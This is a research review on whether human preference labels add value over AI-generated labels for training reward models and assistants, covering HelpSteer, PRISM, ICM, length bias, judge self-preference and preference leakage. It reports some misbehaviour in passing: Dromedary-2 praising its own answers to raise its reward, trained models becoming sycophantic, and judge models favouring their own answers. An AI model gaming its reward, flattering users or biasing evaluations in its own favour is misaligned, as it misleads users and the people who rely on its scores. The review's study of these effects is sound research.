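Humans alone labelled NVIDIA's recent HelpSteer datasets. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five annotators compared each pair of answers and said how much better the preferred one was. Agreement was moderate, at 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team then kept the three most similar judgements for each pair and dropped pairs with a wide spread of opinion or no overall winner. This raised agreement to 0.88 and left 7,118 pairs.

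The strength of each preference turned out to be useful. The team multiplied the ordinary reward-model loss by a number $m$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,m\,\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

When annotators mark one response as "much better" than the other, the pair counts three times as much in training as when they mark it "slightly better". This weighting raised the RewardBench score of a 70B reward model from 91.5 to 92.7. After further improvements, including first training on the annotators' separate helpfulness ratings, the score reached 94.1, the highest of more than 140 models in October 2024.

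The few tests on which this reward model did badly show how a benchmark can understate the value of human labels. It scored within 2.2 points of a Skywork model on three sets of difficult chat questions where people had decided the right answers, but 11 to 19 points behind on three sets where GPT-4 had decided them. The Skywork model's training data included GPT-4's judgements, so part of its lead probably came from learning GPT-4's preferences.

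An assistant's gain from these labels depended heavily on the algorithm. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 55.7 on Arena-Hard before this training. It scored 85.0 after reinforcement learning with the new reward model, but only 52.8 after standard DPO directly on the pairs.

For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40,476 pairs from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Annotators of science and mathematics pairs needed a relevant degree, those judging code needed experience as software engineers, and those judging the 13 languages other than English needed to be fluent. They could search the internet but could not use language models. The team trained reward models on parts of this data, then used them to train Llama 3.3 70B Instruct with reinforcement learning:

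| Data behind the reward model | RM-Bench (reward model) | JudgeBench (reward model) | Arena-Hard (assistant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting assistant) | | | 62.4 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 70.7 | 66.9 | 80.7 |
| General, science and code | 79.9 | 73.7 | 87.0 |
| Multilingual | 82.4 | 69.4 | 69.8 |

The multilingual reward model did best on RM-Bench, mainly because answer length influenced it less. When a wrong answer was longer than the right one, its accuracy fell from 85% to 78%, while the English reward model's fell from 85% to 60%. But the multilingual model produced by far the weakest assistant of the three.

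The gains are also hard to credit to specialist knowledge. A reward model trained only on the software engineers' labels scored 54.8 on JudgeBench's coding questions, while one trained only on general labels scored 59.5. The NVIDIA team suggests this is because it had told its engineers to consider comments and coding style, whereas the benchmark counts only correct code. If so, the engineers' labels were no worse than the general ones but held different information, which the benchmark could not measure.

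HelpSteer3-Preference's advantage over its predecessor could also come from newer prompts, longer conversations or having four times as many pairs. The first reward model in the table was also built on an older Llama model. With the newer model, HelpSteer2-Preference's RM-Bench score rises to 77.3, which closes more than half of its gap to the English reward model. No run used AI labels on the same pairs. Wang, Zeng and colleagues say they know of no evidence on how well language models playing specialists compare with real ones. They point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI still hire specialists to label data, which suggests that these companies find the labels useful but does not show how useful.

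### When annotators disagree

NVIDIA treats disagreement as a fault and filters it out. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined what such filtering discards, using the individual judgements behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Four people labelled each MultiPref pair, and they disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of pairs, not counting those where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference.

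The researchers read samples of these pairs to find out why annotators disagreed. In MultiPref, 38% of the disagreements involved how long an answer should be, 20% an unclear request, and 20% two different ways of refusing. Only 14% involved errors in the answers. One annotator might want a single sentence about ammonia and acids, while another wants the chemistry explained. Neither has made a mistake, so a more accurate labeller would not resolve the disagreement.

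Standard reward models favoured one answer about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, even when trained on every annotator's label. Judge models also consistently picked a winner, and they penalized assistants for refusing or for asking what an unclear request meant. Reward models trained to predict a range of scores for each answer, instead of a single score, were better at identifying the pairs that divided annotators. The human labels therefore contained information about disagreement, but using it required keeping each annotator's label and changing the reward model.

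Training on different people's labels can also change how an assistant behaves. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. They then used DPO to train seven models, each on one group's ratings, with equal numbers of ratings for the groups being compared. On a 100-point scale, models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 points lower for toxicity than those trained on men's, and models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives'. These effects are small, and GPT-4o-mini scored the answers. People within each group also disagreed a lot, so it would be wrong to treat a group's labels as the view of all its members.

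How the researchers handled disagreement among raters made a larger difference. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 24 points, compared with 16 for a majority vote and 4 for using only answers that all raters agreed on. Keeping every rating also provides more training examples, but averaging the ratings for each answer worked nearly as well (23 points), so the extra examples probably do not explain the gap.

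### What a judge model knows about individual people

To learn what different people want, researchers need to know who gave each label. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links ratings from 1,500 people to their detailed profiles, and includes samples that match the UK and US censuses. Its participants discussed values and controversial subjects, where people often disagree.

In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 participants returned after two years to judge models trained on their ratings. The starting model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained on preference data. One version was trained with DPO on everyone's ratings together, and another also learned a separate adjustment for each person. Participants saw one reply from each of four models, without knowing which model wrote which. They chose the starting model 22.0% of the time, the version trained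 on pooled ratings 28.5% and the personalized version 31.8%. They chose the fourth model, which had the person's details in its prompt, the rest of the time.

Human labels therefore improved a model that had already been through preference training, in the opinion of the people who supplied them. But some of the gain came from longer replies, and correcting for length greatly reduced the advantage of the version trained on pooled ratings. Both trained versions also became more sycophantic, meaning they flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Participants rated sycophantic replies higher, so the models learned a habit that people like in the short term but that may not be good for them.

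The researchers then tested whether GPT-4o could stand in for the participants by giving it each person's profile and the same conversations to rank. Its overall ranking of the four models nearly matched the human one, though it swapped the top two. It identified an individual's favourite model only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time, so even a perfect simulation would fall well short of 100%. A judge model may therefore be good enough for measuring what people like on average, but it loses much of the information about individual preferences. GPT-4o is an old model by late 2026, and a newer one or a better method might lose less.

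Human labels can only record preferences between the answers annotators are shown. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that the values people wanted answers to reflect varied far more than the values reflected in answers from 21 language models. For example, some grieving people who ask for support want a reply that draws on their faith, while others want a secular one. If both answers are secular, a label can't record a preference for a religious reply.

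A training experiment confirmed the problem. The researchers had a GPT-4o judge label answers to PRISM's prompts according to one set of values, such as traditional ones. Fine-tuning on the original answers barely moved the models towards those values. When the researchers instead used four deliberately different answers to each prompt, written by a model, the trained models beat the models they started from in roughly 70–90% of comparisons. The same judge labelled the data and scored the results, but it did so for both kinds of answer. The experiment also shows that AI labels can teach a minority preference once someone has specified it, but people are needed to reveal which preferences exist and how common they are.

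The team used varied answers of this kind to collect Community Alignment, which has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in five countries. For 2,582 of its prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, so researchers can see how opinions differ. A model trained on labels from a broad population can still serve some groups less well than others. In *MixDPO* (2026), a small Llama model trained with DPO on PRISM or Community Alignment tended to fit the preferences of under-represented education groups less well than it fit preferences on average. Outsiders can seldom check whose preferences commercial assistants reflect, because major developers have said almost nothing about their annotators' backgrounds since 2022, according to an analysis cited in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025).

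### The cost of a label

Estimates of the cost of a human label vary widely with the task. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a human label on whether a TikTok comment was hate speech cost 8.3 cents, and one from GPT-5.2 cost 0.1 cents. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) gives $0.50 to $1 for a human-annotated training example and 0.1 to 1 cent for one from a language model. For preference data, Lambert estimates about $1 or more, sometimes over $10 per prompt, for a human label and under 1 cent for an AI label.

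Careful human labelling costs several times these amounts because more than one person judges each pair. At $1 a judgement, three to five judgements on each pair in HelpSteer3-Preference would cost about $120,000 to $200,000, and specialists charge more. Community Alignment's annotators earned $28 to $90 an hour.

Users of an assistant provide labels almost for free when it shows them two answers and asks which they prefer. They also know better than any annotator what they meant by their own question, but some of them click at random. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose detecting this by taking the two answers from models of different strength. They model the probability that user $j$ picks the stronger model's answer as

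$$P_j = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta_j\left(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is how often people in general prefer the stronger model and $\eta_j$ is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If $\mu$ is 0.7, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 70% of the time and one with an attentiveness of 0.2 only 54%. The developer then trains only on labels from attentive users. The weakness of this filter is that someone who reads carefully but has unusual tastes may also pick the stronger model about half the time. The filter would then discard exactly the labels that a judge model is least able to supply.

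## Human preferences inherited through teacher models

Researchers can leave every human label out of their own training data and still rely on preferences that another company collected. For example, GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback after OpenAI had trained it with RLHF. When a study compares human labels with GPT-4's, both runs may therefore depend on human preference data, one directly and the other through the teacher model. Matching the number of preference pairs or tuning both runs equally does not remove this confound. Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues (2024) point out in *ALMA* that synthetic training data typically comes from models whose developers used large, usually undisclosed sets of human annotations.

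### From OpenAI's annotators to a small open model

Zephyr, the 7B assistant that Hugging Face trained without new human labels, shows how preferences can pass from one model to another:

1. **OpenAI trains GPT-4.** Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *SALMON*, list its training as SFT, RLHF and AI feedback based on written rules. Their table has question marks for the numbers of human demonstrations and preference labels.
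2. **GPT-4 rates answers for UltraFeedback.** GPT-4 also wrote some of the answers, as did other assistants.
3. **Zephyr trains on the resulting pairs with DPO.**
4. **A GPT-4 judge scores the student,** for example on AlpacaEval.

Suppose OpenAI's annotators liked answers that ended with a safety warning. GPT-4 might then rate an answer about bleach higher if it had one, and Zephyr would learn from those ratings to add warnings. The habit would have come from people, even though Hugging Face would correctly report that it had collected no human labels.

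Lee and colleagues note that training a reward model on AI labels is a form of distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs. Demonstrations can carry preferences too. According to *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023), Alpaca and Vicuna acquired their conversational skills from assistants already trained on human preferences. An SFT model that imitates GPT-4 is therefore not a baseline free of preference data, even if it had no preference stage itself.

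### Two explanations for good AI labels

One explanation is that AI feedback is a compressed form of human preference data. A judge model is trained on annotators' labels and then scores millions of new answers. Lambert describes human preference data as noisy but fairly unbiased, and synthetic preference data as consistent but biased. Training the judge on many labels could produce this difference by averaging out annotators' random mistakes while keeping the ones they share.

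The other explanation is that a judge learned human standards mainly from pretraining. Books, reviews and forum arguments contain countless examples of people praising clear answers and criticizing rude or false ones. Preference training would then mostly teach the model to use standards it already knew, and the human labels would add little information. The two explanations make different predictions:

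| Test | If AI feedback is compressed human labels | If judges rely on pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Use a base model as the labeller | Much worse labels | Labels of similar quality |
| Train judges from different base models on the same labels | Their values become alike | Their values stay different |
| Ask about a taste that people rarely write about | The judge knows it if the annotators' labels covered it | The judge does not know it |
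| Remove human preference labels from the whole lineage | The student loses much of its gain | The student does about as well |

Both explanations could be partly right, and some evidence fits either. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) finds that 21 preference categories capture over 89% of the variation between individuals. Annotators could teach a judge a list this short with relatively few labels, but a base model could also learn it from its pretraining text.

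### Experiments that remove part of the inheritance

Google's labeller had instruction training but no reinforcement learning, and its labels were still about as useful as human ones, so a labeller evidently does not need RLHF. However, the Google labeller's instruction training may have included answers that people had selected. Constitutional AI used a base model to compare answers for harm, but its assistant learned from a model that Anthropic had trained on human helpfulness labels. Sun and colleagues criticize earlier work on AI feedback for inheriting human preferences in this way, and set out to train an assistant from a base model instead.

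Dromedary-2 was built from Llama 2 70B, which wrote its own demonstrations using written principles and six worked examples. The model fine-tuned on these demonstrations then compared pairs of its own answers under further principles, and these comparisons trained a reward model that reads the principles along with each answer. When the assistant began praising its own answers to raise its score, the researchers added a rule against it instead of collecting new labels. Dromedary-2 scored 7.37 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of conversations judged by GPT-4, while Llama 2 Chat, which was trained on over a million human comparisons, scored 6.88.

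The paper's main table lists Dromedary-2 as using no preference annotations, but its reward model first trained on 160,000 human preferences from Anthropic's HH-RLHF. It also trained on 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, which the paper calls synthetic although they come from Reddit users' votes. The final score therefore does not show what an assistant can do without human preference data.

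The paper's less prominent score of 6.91, from before reinforcement learning, is better evidence because the reward model had not yet influenced the model. Written principles and six examples were enough to match Llama 2 Chat on this benchmark. But GPT-4 was still the judge, and the two models had different demonstrations, so the match does not show that Meta's preference labels were useless.

Yasunaga and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 5,000 public demonstrations, then had annotators score 4,000 answers from 0 to 10. They used these scores to train the base model as a judge. In each later round, the project's models wrote 200 answers to each of 50,000 new prompts, the judge picked the best answer to each prompt, and the researchers trained the base model on all the answers selected so far. After ten rounds, GPT-4o gave the resulting assistant an average score of 8.22, compared with 8.25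 for Meta's Llama 3 assistant, which had used millions of human annotations.

This suggests that most of what Meta's annotations contributed was either already in the base model or easy to convey with a few thousand examples. It does not show that those examples can be dropped entirely, since Yasunaga and colleagues report that a base model with only a few examples in its prompt was a noticeably worse judge than one fine-tuned on the human scores. The public demonstrations may also have come from models trained on human preference data.

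*Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024) removes human labels at a later stage of training. A judge trained on synthetic comparisons scored 88.3 on RewardBench, while one trained on HelpSteer2's human labels scored 85.6. Both started from Llama 3 70B Instruct, which scored 75.4 and had already learned from Meta's human annotations. The result shows that this judge could improve without more human labels, but it doesn't show that Meta's original annotations were unnecessary.

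Delta learning needs no judge, but if its two models have had preference training, their answers can still pass on the effects of that training.

### Base models as judges

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tested base models much more directly. Asking a base model which of two answers is better often works little better than guessing, so they looked for a set of labels that made sense together. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), gives a set of labels $D$ the score

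$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i\mid x_i,\,D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)-\mathcal{I}(D)$$

Here $x_i$ is a pair of answers with a claim about which is better, and $y_i$ labels the claim true or false. $P_\theta$ is the probability that the base model assigns to this label, given all the others. $\mathcal{I}(D)$ counts contradictions, such as labelling A better than B and B better than A. $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts.

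If the labels already in the set rank useful answers above refusals for harmless questions about ladders and medicines, the base model might give a 90% probability to the label that ranks the useful answer about bleach higher. Choosing that label adds $\log 0.9=-0.11$ to the sum, while choosing the opposite one adds $\log 0.1=-2.30$. The search starts with eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time. It keeps changes that raise the score and sometimes accepts one that lowers it, though less often as the search continues. People write the claim to be judged, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", but they don't supply any labels.

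Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on labels from three sources and measured its accuracy on new examples. For preference pairs, they treated the majority choice of four people as the correct answer.

| Source of training labels | Preference pairs (Alpaca) | True and false claims (TruthfulQA) |
|---|---|---|
| People (Alpaca) or answer key (TruthfulQA) | 65.5% | 92.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.2% | 81.9% |
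| The base model, using ICM | 68.0% | 90.9% |

The base model's labels predicted human preferences slightly better than human labels did. This is strong evidence against the view that a judge has to learn common human standards from preference data. But each human training label came from a single annotator, so these labels were noisier than the majority votes in the test, and more careful human labelling might have done better than the base model. GPT-4o's labels did about as well as the human ones. Wen and colleagues suggest that the human data in GPT-4o's training may limit its judgement of helpfulness and harmlessness, as the compression explanation would predict, but similar scores on one dataset are weak evidence for that.

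They also built a task designed to make the method fail. In each pair of poems, the one that mentioned the sun counted as better, but the base model was told only to judge which poem was better. Its labels were no more accurate than random guesses. A base model can apply widely shared standards without being told what they are, but it has to be told about an unusual one.

The largest experiment used Claude 4 Sonnet. One reward model was trained on 5,000 pairs labelled by the pretrained version, and another on production-grade human labels. Each reward model was then used to train an assistant through 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. The two assistants scored about the same on average, but the assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

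The human labels produced the more accurate reward model on average. Their advantage was clearest on two difficult test sets, where that model reached 66% accuracy and most others scored close to chance. With the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, the base model's labels were slightly better than the human ones, so pretrained ability alone does not explain when human labels help.

A production reward model based on Claude 4 Opus scored the assistants, and no human raters compared them. If the reward model had learned from human labels similar to those used to train one of the assistants, it should have scored that assistant higher. But it may also share preferences with Claude 4 Sonnet that both models acquired in pretraining, which would raise the other assistant's scores.

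*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that methods like ICM are semi-supervised rather than unsupervised when pretraining is counted, because they rely on what the model learned from human text. A 2025 model's pretraining data probably also includes many answers written by ChatGPT and other assistants, so some preference data may have indirectly influenced even the base model.

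### Values that reward models keep from pretraining

Training a judge on preference labels does not fully replace what it learned earlier. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models score one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Meta's Llama tended to favour words about individual achievement and freedom, while those built on Google's Gemma tended to favour words about love and relationships.

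To rule out differences in training data, the researchers trained Llama and Gemma reward models on identical preference pairs with identical settings. On 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. It took roughly 100,000 pairs from another dataset to largely remove it, and a gap between Qwen and the other two remained. The original base models showed the same pattern, which suggests that the difference did not come from the post-training that developers had already applied to the starting models.

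These results partly support both explanations. Pretraining gave the judges different values, and preference labels moved those values closer together. Christian and colleagues did not train assistants with their reward models, so the effect on full answers is less certain than on one-word scores.

The finding also complicates Google's comparison of human and AI labels. Both sets of reward models started from PaLM 2 XS and were trained on fewer than 100,000 pairs per task. Any values they inherited from PaLM 2 XS would have made the two runs more alike, which may partly explain why raters liked the assistants equally.

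### Measuring what passes from teacher to student

A student model can learn its teacher's preferences without becoming better by human standards. NVIDIA's tests suggest that a Skywork reward model learned some of GPT-4's preferences, but the tests do not show how many.

Human preferences probably transfer unevenly. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* reports fine-tuning two models on data selected for particular preferences. A judge model found significant improvement for nearly 40% of the preferences, but no clear improvement for most of the others. Training for conciseness shortened answers by 60%. If every step from annotator to teacher to student loses some preferences in this way, easily recognized habits such as brevity would transfer best.

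Christian and colleagues provide a measure that could test this. For a possible next token with probability $p$ under one model and $q$ under another, they calculate

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q-\log p)$$

The first factor keeps very rare tokens from dominating the comparison. If training on a teacher's labels lowers the chance that a student opens its answer about bleach with "Sorry" from 0.2 to 0.05, that token scores −0.17. Christian and colleagues checked the measure by training a Gemma model to favour ten words about authority, and the measure identified those words better than the alternatives they tried. Researchers could use the measure to compare a student before and after training, then check whether the changes match those that preference training made in the teacher.

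### A lineage without human preference labels

To decide between the two explanations, researchers would have to control human preference data from the base model onwards:

1. Pretrain a base model on text from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, or remove chatbot answers from newer text.
2. Make two teachers from it with the same demonstrations, prompts and algorithm. Human labels guide one teacher's preference training, and the base model's own labels guide the other's. Annotators and the base model work from the same written principles.
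3. Have each teacher answer a new set of prompts, then have both teachers label both sets of answers. This produces four datasets, one for each combination of answers and labels.
4. Train a fresh copy of the base model on each dataset.
5. Have people who labelled nothing for either teacher compare the four students, and count false refusals separately.

Changing the labels and the answers separately would show what students inherit from a teacher's judgement and from its writing, respectively. Training a fifth student directly on human labels would show how much is lost or gained when those labels pass through a teacher. The comparisons have to be large, because detecting a true win rate of 52% with 80% probability takes about 4,900 independent judgements.

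Wen and colleagues ran part of this experiment by training two Claude assistants, one with human preference labels and one without, but they did not use those assistants as teachers for another generation. The pairs also came from Anthropic's production data, and assistants trained on human preferences may have written the answers. Their result favours the pretraining explanation for common standards of helpfulness and safety, but it does not show how much human data had entered by other routes.

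### What developers disclose

Outsiders cannot reconstruct these lineages for most commercial assistants. OpenAI published how many comparison prompts it used for InstructGPT, and Meta published how many comparisons it used for Llama 2, but the table by Sun and colleagues already had question marks for ChatGPT, Claude and GPT-4 in 2023. Wen and colleagues used production-grade human labels, which shows that Anthropic still had such data for work on Claude 4 in 2025, but not what share of Claude's preference training data came from humans.

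NVIDIA is more open than most developers about its training data. According to Lambert's 2026 textbook, its Nemotron models use both human preference data from the company Scale AI and feedback from language models. Lambert also describes companies training large, unreleased models only to produce data for other models. Some developers now combine several specialist teachers in one student model, and others have a language model write a separate scoring guide for each prompt. Human preferences could enter through any of these models, so even a published count of a developer's own human labels would cover only part of the human influence on its assistant.

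## Why many of the comparisons cannot settle the question

Even if we knew exactly where a model's preferences came from, we still couldn't tell whether human labels are worth their price. When researchers compare human and AI labels on the same pairs, the resulting assistants' scores often differ by only one or two percentage points. Most evaluations are too small to detect a gap of that size, and biases in how people and judge models score answers can easily exceed it.

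### How many comparisons a small difference takes

Suppose that raters would prefer the assistant trained on human labels 52% of the time if they could compare it with its AI-labelled rival forever. A researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting this, using the usual 5% significance level. The number of independent comparisons needed is

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5\times0.5}+0.84\sqrt{0.52\times0.48}}{0.52-0.50}\right)^2\approx 4{,}900$$

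The square roots measure how much a single win or loss varies by chance. The factor 1.96 sets the 5% significance level, and 0.84 sets the 80% chance of success. Since the gap is squared, a gap half as large takes about four times as many comparisons:

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 65% | 85 |

AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, which is about enough to distinguish a 55% win rate from 50%. Three people's ratings of the same two answers are not three independent comparisons, because raters tend to agree.

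Lee and colleagues collected about 2,000 sets of answers for human evaluation, each rated by three people, and spread them over three tasks and several experiments. This was enough to detect a difference between win rates of 74% and 68% over the SFT model, but the difference between 71% and 68% was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). So although they found that raters liked the two kinds of assistant equally, there could still be a real difference of a few points.

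In one study, researchers noticed that the summarizer trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details, such as the author's age, while the one trained on AI labels sometimes wrote run-on sentences. Annotators then ranked 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence, and the scores did not differ significantly. With 70 comparisons, a researcher has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true win rate is at least about 67%.

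To show that two assistants are about equally good, a researcher needs an equivalence test. This means choosing in advance the largest difference that would not matter, then checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within that margin. If the assistants really are equal, the number of comparisons needed for an 80% chance of passing is

$$n=\left(\frac{(1.645+1.282)\times 0.5}{\delta}\right)^2$$

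where $\delta$ is the margin. A margin of two points takes about 5,400 comparisons, and one of five points takes about 860. The right margin depends on price, since a developer might accept a three-point loss to cut labelling costs by 90%. The 50% result for summaries would probably pass a five-point test, but the length-corrected figure of 47% might not.

### Differences between identical runs

A confidence interval based on test prompts does not account for randomness in training. Lambert and colleagues repeated Tülu 3's supervised fine-tuning with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. Five 8B runs averaged between 59.8 and 60.1 on the benchmarks, with a standard deviation of 0.13 points. Three 70B runs averaged between 70.0 and 72.6, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. The difference between two runs varies more than the score of either run,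 with a standard deviation of about 0.2 points at 8B and about 1.9 at 70B.

A half-point gap between two datasets is unlikely to come from the random seed alone at 8B, but a two-point gap easily could at 70B. Even the 3.3-point lead over UltraFeedback in the Tülu 3 team's own 70B tests is less than two standard deviations. However, three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, with a 95% interval at 70B of 0.7 to about 8 points. Preference training that always starts from the same SFT model may also vary less between seeds than SFT does.

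Many published differences between datasets are within this range. In the comparison by Ivison and colleagues, nine of the 14 datasets left the 13B model within 1.3 points of the SFT average. Some of these small differences are real if that model varies as little as the 8B one, but if it varies as much as the 70B one, only the largest changes can be distinguished from that variation, such as UltraFeedback's 4.2-point gain and the 5.3-point loss from the newer Chatbot Arena votes.

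Choosing the best run adds another bias. The Tülu 3 team kept the best-scoring SFT run at each size, which is sensible when releasing a model. At 70B, that run scored 1.1 points above the average of the three runs. A study that compared the best of three runs on one dataset with a single run on another would inflate the first dataset's score by about a point.

Repeating a comparison on several models or datasets can reveal a small but consistent difference. Djuhera and colleagues found that UltraFeedback beat the human-labelled HelpSteer2 on all eight of their models. If the datasets were equally good, one or the other would win all eight comparisons only 0.8% of the time, assuming the models are independent. Similarly, PPO beat DPO by only 0.7 points on average, but it led on all five datasets, and a paired test on the five differences gives a p-value of about 0.04. Such consistency makes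 chance a less likely explanation, but the difference could still come from a confound that all the runs share, such as HelpSteer2's much smaller size.

### Longer answers win

People and judge models both tend to prefer longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in a judge model by changing only the instructions to the model under test. When told to be concise, a version of GPT-4 won 22.9% of comparisons with its own standard answers. When told to give as much detail as possible, it won 64.3%. Preference data that taught a model only to write more could therefore produce a large apparent gain.

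Their correction estimates how much length contributes to each win. In simplified notation, it fits

$$P(\text{win})=\sigma\big(a+b\,\tanh(\Delta/s)+c\,d_x\big)$$

Here $a$ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, $\Delta$ is the difference in length between their answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference. The function $\tanh$ levels off, so each extra paragraph adds less than the one before. The last term adjusts for how hard prompt $x$ is for the baseline. Setting $\Delta$ to zero and averaging over the prompts gives the corrected win rate.

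Suppose $a$ is 0.2, $b$ is 0.8 and the last term is zero. If the model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the formula predicts a win rate of 69%. With answers of equal length, it predicts 55%, so the difference in length adds 14 points.

After this correction, GPT-4's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the same instructions. The correlation between AlpacaEval's and Chatbot Arena's model rankings also rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Open models trained with RLHF fell the most in the corrected ranking, which suggests that some had benefited from the judge's bias toward long answers. Chatbot Arena's human voters may also favor long answers, so agreement with them does not show that the bias is gone.

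Lee and colleagues corrected for length with a simpler regression on the ratio of the two answers' lengths. The correction shrank the gains on summaries and reduced direct scoring's win rate over the reward-model method from 60% to 56%. They also tried the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, but after the correction neither human nor AI labels produced a meaningful improvement over SFT, so a tie there would have been little evidence of which labels were better.

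Correcting for length can remove real quality along with padding. An answer that warns against mixing bleach with ammonia or acids is longer than one that mentions only ammonia, but it is also better. If human labellers reward completeness more than a judge model does, correcting for length will hide part of what their labels contributed. Lee and colleagues suggest the better solution of training the assistants to write answers of similar length.

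### Judge models favour familiar answers

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told who wrote them. A model might rank its own answer highly because the answer is good, so the researchers compared different judges' rankings of the same answer:

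$$D=\text{average rank from the other seven judges}-\text{rank from the model that wrote it}$$

$D$ is how many places higher a model ranks its own answer than the other judges do on average. If the other judges rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, $D$ is 1. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). The bias was about half as large in simulated consultations with patients.

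Other studies find more variation between judges. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, *UDA* (2025) reports self-preference ranging from −38% to +90%, so some judges underrated their own answers. A developer therefore cannot correct for this bias by subtracting the same amount from every judge's scores. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) recommends comparing a judge's scores with independent "gold" judgements of the same answers. Like the measure $D$, this comparison separates bias from quality.

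Model judges can favor their own answers even when the criteria are clear. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked judges whether answers met requirements that a program can check, such as using no commas. When an answer had failed a requirement, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it if the answer was their own. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. A majority vote of judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not remove it. The bias was strongest when judges compared two answers directly, as they do to produce a win rate.

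In experiments on preference data, the judge has rarely written the answers it scores, but it may have supplied the training data. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured how much this matters. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned a copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers. Both teachers judged both students. The leakage score measures how far each teacher's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two teachers' win rates for that student:

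$$\text{leakage}=\frac12\left(\frac{W_{11}-\overline W_1}{\overline W_1}+\frac{W_{22}-\overline W_2}{\overline W_2}\right)$$

$W_{11}$ is the first student's win rate as judged by its own teacher, and $\overline W_1$ is its average win rate across both teachers. $W_{22}$ and $\overline W_2$ are the same for the second student. The score was 23.6% after SFT on the teachers' answers, and 5.2% when the teachers only labelled preference pairs for DPO.

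For a student with an average win rate of 50%, a score of 5.2% means its own teacher rates it about five points higher than the other teacher does. This gap is larger than most of the differences between human and AI labels in controlled comparisons. However, the effect varies a lot between teachers. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B as the teachers, the SFT score was close to zero.

Using another model from the same company as the judge helps only partly. When GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro replaced the teachers as judges, the SFT score was still 8.9%. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which are less closely related to the teachers, it was 2.8%. Hiding the student's identity would not help much, because the judges could hardly recognize their students' answers. Rewriting the answers to remove differences in style roughly halved the leakage for the GPT and Gemini pair. In a separate test,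 Li and colleagues calibrated GPT-4's judgements on held-out examples, which reduced a measure of its bias from 17.8 to 7.3. Prompting the judge to avoid the bias did not help.

Human evaluators can also favour one set of labels. AlpacaFarm drew its labellers and judges from the same pool, which favours human labels. Anthropic instructed the judges in its Constitutional AI evaluation to penalize evasive answers, and this favours AI labels. Neither study measured the size of the effect. InstructGPT offers a better check because it included a second group of graders who had not labelled any of its training data.

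### Small models, short chats and English

The cleanest swaps of human and AI labels used small assistants, such as AlpacaFarm's 7B model and the 3B model of Xu and colleagues. Most of the dataset comparisons used models of 13 billion parameters or fewer. They also concentrated on English and short exchanges. Ivison and colleagues did not test other languages and removed multi-turn conversations and tie votes from the Chatbot Arena data.

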